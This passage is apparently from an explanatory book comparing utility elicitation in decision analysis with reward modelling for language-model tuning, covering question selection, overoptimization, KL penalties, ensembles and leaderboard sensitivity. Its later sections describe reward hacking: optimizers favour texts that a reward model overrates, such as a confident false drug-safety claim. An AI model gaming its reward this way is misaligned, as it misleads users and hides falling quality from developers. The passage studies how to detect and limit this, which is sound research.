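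Suppose the family has three flats left to choose from: a quiet one, a cheap one and a large one. The analyst has narrowed the family's preferences down to three candidate utility functions, which she considers equally likely.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet flat | 100 | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Cheap flat | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Large flat | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

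If she has to recommend a flat now, she should choose the quiet one, which has an expected utility of 90. But she could first ask whether the family prefers the quiet flat or the cheap one. If they say "quiet", candidates 1 and 2 remain, and the quiet flat is best under both. If they say "cheap", only candidate 3 remains, and the cheap flat is best. Either way the family gets a flat with a utility of 100, so the question is worth 10 points.

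She could instead ask whether they prefer the cheap flat or the large one. If they say "large", only candidate 1 remains and she recommends the quiet flat. If they say "cheap", candidates 2 and 3 remain. The quiet flat then averages 85 and the cheap one 75, so she still recommends the quiet one. This question rules out as many candidates on average as the other one, but it is worth nothing because neither answer changes the recommendation.

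The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question is

EVOI = Σ P(answer) · (best expected utility after that answer) − (best expected utility now)

summed over the possible answers. If answering takes effort, the analyst should ask only when the EVOI is greater than the cost of that effort.

### Asking the most valuable question first

Bayesian elicitation starts with a probability distribution over the utility functions a person might have, often estimated from data on other people, and updates it after each answer. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applies this to prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can choose between two tests for Down's syndrome, or have neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one raises it more. The best choice depends heavily on how she feels about each possible outcome,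 though doctors had often recommended testing to every woman over 35.

Chajewska and colleagues' model had 108 outcomes, far too many for a full series of standard gambles on each. They instead ask one gamble question, update the distribution, and then choose the question with the highest expected value of information (EVOI), which is often about a different outcome. They stop when the expected loss from following the current recommendation falls below a threshold.

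The method was tested on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. With the looser of two thresholds, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the worst loss from 0.28 to 0.087. The questions were fairly easy, because most were far from the point where the woman would have been indifferent. But the answers came from the recorded utility functions, so the test leaves out mistakes that a woman might make when answering the questions herself.

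Picking the best single question can fail when only a combination of answers would change the decision. Suppose a flat in town is worth 60 to the family. A flat in the country is worth 100 if they mind neither the commute nor the lack of shops, and 0 otherwise. The analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that they mind the commute and, independently, a 50% chance that they mind the lack of shops. The country flat therefore has an expected utility of 25, which rises to 50 if she learns that they don't mind one of the two. That is still below 60, so neither question has any value by itself. Asking both is worth 10 points, because there is a one in four chance that they mind neither, and the family then gains 40 by choosing the country flat.

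To avoid this problem, Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats the whole interview as a planning problem. The person's utility function is hidden, each question carries a penalty, and making the decision ends the interview. The model allows for wrong answers. Planning several questions ahead takes much more computation, so he approximates the value of each question before the interview begins. He acknowledges that averaging over candidate utility functions requires them to share a scale, so 10 points under candidate 1 in the table have to mean as much as 10 points under candidate 3.

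### Comparing challengers with the current best

Bayesian elicitation can also use comparisons instead of gambles. In *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Guo and Sanner (2010) describe each item by its attributes and learn how much a person values each one. With 20 items, their program took about 10 seconds to find the most valuable pair to ask about. Considering only pairs that included the item with the highest expected utility so far cut this to about one second. They lost very little by doing so, because after the second question the unrestricted search always picked such a pair anyway.

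This makes sense when the goal is to choose one item, because the choice changes only if something beats the current favorite. On lists of 120 computers and 506 housing records, the restricted method was among the fastest at reducing loss. The users were simulated, though, and their answers came from a Bradley-Terry model that allowed indifference.

Cohn and Singh give a more general reason to ask about decisions directly in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*. No question with k possible answers has a higher EVOI than the best question that asks the person to choose between k decisions. So in the example with the dose and the spelling mistake, no single two-answer question would be better than asking the clinic which of the two models it wants. Asking directly works only if the person can judge the decisions, and few people could judge two chatbots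 without seeing many of their responses.

### Asking until the worst loss is small enough

An analyst may have no data from similar people and no good reason to consider the candidate utility functions equally likely. Minimax regret does without these probabilities. In Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, the regret of a decision d under a utility function u is

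R(d, u) = (expected utility of the best decision under u) − (expected utility of d under u)

The analyst finds the largest regret each decision could have under any utility function that fits the answers so far, and recommends the decision with the smallest. She keeps asking questions until that decision's largest possible regret is acceptable.

Of the three flats, the quiet one has a largest regret of 30, under candidate 3, and the other two each have a largest regret of 100. Asking "quiet or cheap?" reduces the regret to zero whatever the answer. Asking "cheap or large?" reduces it to zero if the family says "large" but leaves it at 30 if they say "cheap". This second question can't change the recommendation, so its EVOI is zero, but it still has some value here because the answer "large" would prove the recommendation right.

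Wang and Boutilier compare three rules for choosing the next question. A rule that scores each question by its least helpful answer can fail to identify a useful question, because every question may have some answer that leaves the regret unchanged. A rule that averages the improvement over both answers can keep choosing a question whose answer is already known. The third rule weights each answer by its probability. It did considerably better than the others in their tests, but it requires some of the probabilities that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

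Mistaken answers are a bigger problem. If a method assumes that answers are free of error, each answer rules out every utility function that conflicts with it, so one mistake can permanently eliminate the right one. Guo and Sanner raise this objection. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in seven questions is 52 percent. Raters of long responses probably make mistakes at least this often.

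Some newer MCDA methods tolerate contradictions. *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (Li, Zhang and Pedrycz, 2024) sorts options into ordered categories, such as credit ratings. After each answer, the method looks for the most informative option to ask about next, and the decision-maker assigns it to a category. The fitted function may contradict some of these assignments, at a penalty. Reducing uncertainty makes more sense as a goal here than with the flats, because every option's category is part of the result.

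### Why reward models need a different rule

A reward model also has to judge many responses, most of which don't exist yet. Developers usually sample pairs of responses from the model they are tuning, without selecting the pairs most worth comparing, and hope that the reward model's scores will generalize to the tuned model's later responses.

People who tune language models on human comparisons could in principle choose questions by their expected value of information (EVOI), treating the tuned model as the decision. But for each possible question, they would have to work out how each answer would change the reward model, tune a language model on each version, and compare the results. In their 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a rule that needed less computation. They trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the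 models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and wrote that ideally one would use EVOI. On some tasks, their rule did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Disagreement between reward models is a better guide to which comparisons to ask for than a predicted probability near 50 percent. A single reward model may give two responses equal scores because it has not learned to tell them apart, or because raters are evenly split. More labels help only in the first case.

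The Bradley-Terry model also implies how much a comparison teaches. Suppose a score is a weight times one feature of the text, and two responses differ by δ on that feature. If raters prefer one of them with probability p, a single comparison provides information about the weight equal to

p(1 − p) · δ²

At a 50 percent preference, p(1 − p) is 0.25. At 95 percent it is 0.0475, so for the same δ a developer needs about five obvious comparisons to learn as much as from one close comparison. But comparing two paraphrases is nearly useless for this purpose, because they differ so little that δ² is tiny. The best pairs differ a lot in content but are close in overall quality, like the short warning about warfarin and the long, sympathetic answer, though raters may also find these pairs the hardest.

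When the Bradley-Terry model does not match the data, the fitted scores depend on how often each pair appears. Selecting close pairs therefore changes the scores as well as speeding up learning. Random sampling is slower but keeps the mix of pairs that the language model produces. A developer who selects pairs could correct for this by giving over-represented pairs less weight, but would lose some of the added speed.

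### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues identify the margin, the gap between the true scores of two responses, as one of two quantities that determine how many comparisons a reward model needs. The model ranks the two responses correctly if its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself, so larger margins leave more room for error.

Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter when the reward model is used. In Bradley's taste test, it would have been zero if tasters had compared version 1 only with 2 and version 3 only with 4. For any two score functions f and g that the network could learn, Pukdee and colleagues compute

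(average squared disagreement about the gaps between compared responses) / (variance of f − g among test responses to the same prompt)

and define connectivity, λ, as the smallest value of this ratio. When λ is small, some pair of functions looks almost the same on the training comparisons and quite different on the test responses.

They prove that, with high probability and for any k above zero,

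accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D · C / (k² · λ)

Here accuracy is the share of test pairs ranked correctly, D is a constant, and C grows with the network's flexibility and shrinks as the number of comparisons rises. Halving k, the gap the developer wants to get right, quadruples the second term. The guarantee is worst-case and applies to data that fit the Bradley-Terry model.

They tested both quantities on artificial data. When they spread out the true scores evenly without changing the order, the network ranked responses more accurately, especially with few comparisons. Making the losing responses very good or very bad lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

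For a developer, the most useful test compared losing responses drawn at random with a mix chosen to maximize connectivity. The chosen mix always had higher connectivity. It improved accuracy when the margins were large, but random sampling did just as well when they were small. Two responses from the same language model are often close in quality, so ordinary RLHF data may be nearer to the small-margin case.

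Pukdee and colleagues also trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public data set. They tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of those data sets.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

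SHP did better than the two safety-focused data sets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF had less of both quantities than HH-RLHF and was about equally accurate, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on data similar to its own. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. The clearest finding is that the source of the comparisons changed accuracy by 8 percentage points with the number of labels fixed. A developer should therefore probably focus on choosing prompts before choosing pairs.

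Pukdee and colleagues say it is unclear how a developer could increase the margins in practice, because the true scores are what the comparisons are supposed to reveal. They also leave open how best to improve connectivity, though a developer can compute it from the data.

### What sparsity saves

If a family has four criteria, an analyst can build a usable model of its preferences from a few answers, because there are only a few numbers to estimate. A reward model, by contrast, may compute its score from thousands of features. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) examines how many fewer comparisons a developer would need if only a few of these features mattered.

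Suppose the score is a weighted sum of d features, and the developer has n comparisons. In general, the smallest achievable error shrinks in proportion to d/n. If only k of the weights are nonzero, it shrinks in proportion to

k · ln(d/k) / n

even though the developer does not know which k they are. With 2,048 features of which 100 matter, d is 2,048 and k · ln(d/k) is about 302. Ignoring constants, the developer needs about a seventh as many comparisons.

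The method that achieves this rate must search every possible set of 100 features, which is impractical. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This pushes many weights to exactly zero. If the features are not too strongly correlated, the error then shrinks in proportion to k · ln(d) / n, and the saving in the example falls to a factor of about 2.7.

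They tried the penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with 2,048 features in its last layer, and trained only the weights on those features. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose by at least 3 percent. When they trained the whole network, the gain was 0.9 percent at the best setting of the penalty.

With 800 comparisons from one data set, about 4.5 percent of the learned weights were nonzero, and with 3,200 comparisons about 7.5 percent were. These shares depend partly on the penalty, so they don't show that human preferences depend on so few features. Yao and colleagues halved the penalty when they quadrupled the data, in line with their theory, and a weaker penalty leaves more weights nonzero. A model with 2,048 free weights and 800 comparisons can also easily overfit, so part of the gain may come from restraining the weights in any way. Even if the sparsity is real, the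 features are inside a network, and a person may not be able to name them as the family can name rent and noise.

### The cost of reading long responses

A gamble about one health outcome takes a short paragraph to describe, but the two original warfarin answers take about three minutes to read, so a rater can compare at most 20 pairs like them an hour. At this rate, one comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts that InstructGPT used for its reward model would take 1,650 hours. No single rater can give a developer more than a small fraction of that time, which is one reason to pool the answers of many raters.

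Reading time also changes which question is best. Boutilier's model gives each question its own cost, which for text depends mainly on length. A selection rule that halves the number of comparisons saves no time if the pairs it picks take twice as long to read. Studies of active selection should therefore measure raters' time as well as the number of labels.

When two long answers differ in only one paragraph, the developer could show the rater just that paragraph. This is much faster, but the rater may miss a contradiction with the rest of the answer. Raters can also overwhelmingly favor one answer in such a pair because of a small difference, which distorts a Bradley-Terry fit, as happened with the flawed copy of the warfarin answer.

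Bayesian elicitation suits long responses better when the aim is to learn about one person. If three comparisons were enough to choose between a few versions of a chatbot, the user would spend nine minutes on them. That is reasonable for someone who will use the chatbot every day, but too long for someone with a single question, such as whether they can take ibuprofen.

### Asking questions in words

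A language model can ask people about their preferences without making them read two long answers. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had models interview people about what they wanted to read, their moral judgments, and rules for validating email addresses. The models asked open questions or invented borderline cases for people to judge. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote or examples they labeled. People also said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of.

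When a language model questions its user, it brings back much of utility elicitation, because the person answering will use the result and each question can depend on the last answer. But a language model that improvises questions has no explicit distribution over utility functions, so it may ask about something that could not change its response. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal et al., 2024) combines language models with Bayesian elicitation. A language model proposes the features that might matter, a Bayesian method picks the most informative question about them, and the language model puts that question into ordinary words. In the paper's user studies, the combination did better than either approach alone.

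The Bayesian part of such a system still depends on a model of the user. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, by Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, avoids this for recommender systems by training functions to estimate the value of a question without first building a probabilistic model of preferences and answers. This requires suitable training data, which a developer is more likely to have for films than for rare medical questions.

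Conversation doesn't remove the older difficulties. If the language model never proposes noise as a feature, no choice of questions will reveal that the family wants a quiet street. Asking about a preference can also shape it. The new considerations people reported may have helped them discover what they wanted, or the interviewer may have suggested them. A language model could at least cross-check the answers, as an analyst does, with little effort.

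EVOI also helps decide when a chatbot should ask at all. Suppose 60 percent of people who ask about warfarin want a brief answer and 40 percent want an explanation. A chatbot that always answers briefly would suit 60 percent. One that asks first could suit everyone, but would take a few seconds longer. No answer about style, however, could change the decision to warn the man against ibuprofen, so the chatbot should give the warning immediately and then ask whether he wants to know why.

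## What is done with the fitted score

When the analyst has finished asking questions, she uses the fitted function to rank a few flats the family had already listed, and the family sees the ranking before signing a lease. A developer gives the fitted score to an optimizer, which adjusts a language model to write texts that score highly, though raters have read almost none of those texts.

### A shortlist and a search

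Suppose the function's top choice is a flat over a bar, because the family were thinking of traffic when they answered questions about noise. They see the address and object. The family can then change their answers, as Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025) note in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, so a mistake in the function usually leads only to another conversation.

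The short list also reduces the risk of a bad choice, because a function that ranks five flats has only five chances to overrate one. A 150-word answer with only ten plausible choices for each word could take 10¹⁵⁰ forms, and the optimizer favors those that score highest. These may be unlike anything the raters compared, so the developer relies most heavily on scores that the raters' answers barely support.

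### How selection favors errors

Overoptimization means optimizing an imperfect score so hard that true quality falls. The simplest kind of error does not cause this. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from more responses then widens the average gap between the winner's score and its quality, but still raises its quality. If a developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), the winner scores 2.50 above the mean on average, but its true quality is only 1.25 above the mean because it won partly through a favorable error. With 1,000 responses, the winner's score averages 4.58 above the mean and its quality averages 2.29 above.

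Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if this were the only kind of error, true quality would keep rising with the score. They think true quality falls mainly because of texts unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the responses raters compared, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

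Suppose one response in 1,000 to the warfarin question contains a long, reassuring passage with a false claim, and such passages rarely appeared in the comparisons. The reward model gives this response a score of 5, but its true quality is −5. The other responses have a mean true quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's scores for them match their true quality exactly.

| Responses to choose from | Chance of picking a false one | Average score | Average true quality |
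|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 4.4 | −2.0 |

A developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem either. Only about 0.2 percent of random pairs include a false response, so the model would be right on about 99.8 percent of pairs.

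### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring true quality with human raters would take a very large number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on 90 percent of these labels. They then optimized responses to score well on the smaller models and used the large one to measure true quality. As optimization continued, true quality first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

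Two formulas fitted the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants fitted separately for each method. True quality, measured from the starting model's level, was about

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning

Quality returns to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaked under the first formula, and at about 2.7 times that distance under the second. The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on up to 60,000.

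Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak and reduced the later decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more, though only two sizes were tested. The experiment treats the large reward model's labels as the truth, so it leaves out errors that human raters miss.

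Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. A correction for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

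More recent evidence suggests that the effect persists. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, training on medical rubrics raised coverage but halved appropriateness.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most

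σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Even someone who always found the best of those 2pM responses would gain only about as much as the best of 2pM random draws. Moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit.

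In a test of the dependence on M, a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true quality that best-of-n sampling reached with each trained model, using up to 8,192 responses, rose roughly linearly with the square root of ln M.

On that curve, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A curve based on ln M fitted the smallest reward model almost as well and gives 150 million instead. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but on either curve, extra comparisons of the same kind bring slowly shrinking returns. Aouad and colleagues did not use human raters or tune a language model, and their main results concern the height of the peak, not the size of the fall after it.

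### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The tuning objective described earlier subtracts β times the KL divergence from the average score. If the language model could represent any distribution, the best solution would be

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

so a response's probability grows with its score but also depends on how likely the starting model was to write it. The rare false response starts with a probability of 0.1 percent, and its high score has to overcome that disadvantage.

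At β = 2, the tuned model writes a false response about 1 percent of the time, and average true quality rises from 0 to 0.44. At β = 1, the figures are 8 percent and 0.50. At β = 0.5, they are 75 percent and −3.2. A strong penalty keeps the false response rare, but it also limits the increase in good responses, because it restricts all changes to the model, whether good or bad.

Gao and colleagues similarly found that, at a given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same whatever the penalty, so adding a penalty was equivalent to stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

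KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how hard a developer has optimized. Reinforcement learning produced much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. A targeted change can also alter a model's behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. For example, if a chatbot changed only its answers about drug interactions, the average divergence over all prompts would be small.

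Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the limit on KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify raising the limit by about 2.3, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from about ten times as many responses. A developer still has to find a suitable starting limit by measuring true quality.

### Fresh comparisons during tuning

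A developer can instead repair the score as the language model changes, pausing to collect comparisons of its current responses. In the example, one response in 1,000 was false at the start, so about 0.2 percent of random pairs included a false response. After selection from 100 responses, 9.5 percent of the chosen responses are false, and about 18 percent of new pairs would include one. Raters now have many chances to mark false responses down, but if they don't notice the false claims, the new comparisons will confirm the mistake.

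Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final true quality increases by

b · d · ln k

compared with a single round. Going from one round to four therefore helps as much as going from four to 16. This is a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. It also implies that fresh comparisons do not help with ordinary random error, whose effect is part of a.

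MCDA has a counterpart in multiobjective optimization, where there are too many options to list. An engineer designing a bridge might have a computer search through shapes and materials for designs that are cheap, light and strong. Hüllermeier and Słowiński write that when a method combines this search with questions, the answers concern only the current stage of the search. The engineer might compare a few of the latest designs, and the computer would then search near the ones she prefers. This resembles the repeated collection of comparisons in RLHF, except that the engineer judges designs on named criteria and can reject the final one.

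### Keeping every function that fits

New comparisons correct a score after it has misdirected the search. An analyst can also check beforehand which conclusions the answers support. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) introduced robust ordinal regression, which does this by using every value function that fits the answers, not just one.

In this method, one option is necessarily preferred to another if it scores at least as high under every compatible function, and possibly preferred if it does so under at least one.

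Suppose the pharmacist judges responses on accuracy and clarity, and her value function is a weighted sum with weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on clarity. She makes two comparisons:

- She prefers a response with 80 for accuracy and 40 for clarity to one with 50 and 60. This requires 30w > 20(1 − w), so w is above 0.4.
- She prefers a response with 50 for accuracy and 90 for clarity to one with 80 and 20. This requires 70(1 − w) > 30w, so w is below 0.7.

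The analyst has three new responses to rank. The values change linearly with w, so she only needs to check both ends of w's range.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 90 | 50 | 66 | 78 |
| Response B | 50 | 90 | 74 | 62 |
| Response C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A and B are both necessarily preferred to C. The pharmacist never compared them with C, and neither is better than C on both criteria, but her two answers are enough to rule C out. Either preference is possible between A and B, because A scores higher if w is above 0.5 and B scores higher if it is below. A method that chose the weight with the largest margin would set w to 0.6 and rank A first, without showing that her answers also allow B to rank first.

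The analyst can then ask the pharmacist to compare A with B. Greco and colleagues note that each new comparison adds to the necessary preferences and removes some of the possible ones, so the two sets converge. If she is tired of questions, the analyst can use minimax regret, which favors A because A could be at most 8 points worse than B, while B could be up to 16 points worse than A.

The analyst could also sample weights from the range and count how often each response wins. If all weights between 0.4 and 0.7 are equally likely, A beats B in two thirds of the samples. But the pharmacist did not supply that assumption, and robust ordinal regression treats every compatible function as equally credible without assigning probabilities.

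With more criteria, a computer checks each pair by linear programming. To test whether A is necessarily preferred to C, it searches for a function that fits all the answers and scores C above A. If none exists, the preference is necessary.

Whether a preference is "necessary" depends on which functions the analyst allows. Hüllermeier and Słowiński explain that the method normally allows any additive function whose curves never slope downward. One such function, which gives no extra value to accuracy above 60, can fit both of the pharmacist's answers and still rank C above A, so the preference for A over C would no longer be necessary.

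A neural network can represent far more functions than this. For almost any two texts that raters have not compared, one network could score the first higher and another could score the second higher, while both fit the data equally well. If a developer allowed every such network, almost no preference between new texts would be necessary. Raters' answers are also noisy, so a network that reproduced all of them would be fitting their mistakes.

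### Ensembles and cautious scores

Reward-model ensembles are a practical substitute. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, for example with different random starting values, and treats disagreement between them as a sign that a score is unreliable. A cautious developer might use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose three reward models give the false warfarin response scores of 5, 4 and −1, and give a good response 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0. The false response has the higher average, 2.7 against 2.2, but its lowest score is −1, compared with 2.0 for the good one. A developer who compares lowest scores will choose the good response. However, the same method can also lead the developer to reject an excellent but unusual answer, because the reward models' scores for it can also differ widely.

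Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles and cautious scoring reduced overoptimization. According to the title of one paper they cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", another name for overoptimization. They also cite a proof that tuning on the ordinary maximum-likelihood score can fail where a cautious version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover suitable responses.

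This kind of caution resembles robust ordinal regression, because both avoid relying on a single function when others fit the same answers. But the linear program can establish that no allowed function reverses a preference, while five networks may agree even though others that training could produce would disagree. If one in ten of those possible networks would give the false response a low score, an ensemble of five has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of including none of them. The real chance may be higher, because networks trained from the same language model on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes. Optimizing the cautious score also favors texts that all five networks overrate.

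The two methods also handle unresolved cases differently. The analyst can tell the pharmacist that her answers do not settle the choice between A and B. An ensemble also detects some unresolved cases, but a cautious score converts the ensemble's uncertainty back into a single number so that tuning can continue.

The cautious score that Siththaranjan and colleagues used guards against disagreement between raters rather than between reward models.

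### Removing a few comparisons

A developer can also test a conclusion by removing some of the data and fitting the model again. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* for leaderboards, which rank language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores exactly. The recalculation confirmed the changes they report, but the method may miss smaller sets of votes that would have the same effect.

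| Data | Comparisons removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes recorded surprising losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above another version of GPT-4. If a Bradley-Terry fit gives a model a 95 percent chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

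This is a worst-case test. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and the result reflects how close the top two models were as much as the quality of the votes. When two models are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one loses little. The basketball result also shows that this sensitivity is not limited to comparisons of text. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions, but it also ranked only six models, so larger gaps between them may partly explain its stability.

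The experiment tested leaderboards, so it does not show how sensitive reward models are. A leaderboard has one score per language model, while a reward model derives its scores for millions of texts from shared parameters, so removing one comparison can slightly change many scores. To run the same test on RLHF, a developer would have to remove the influential comparisons, retrain the reward model, retune the language model, and check whether the man taking warfarin got the same advice.
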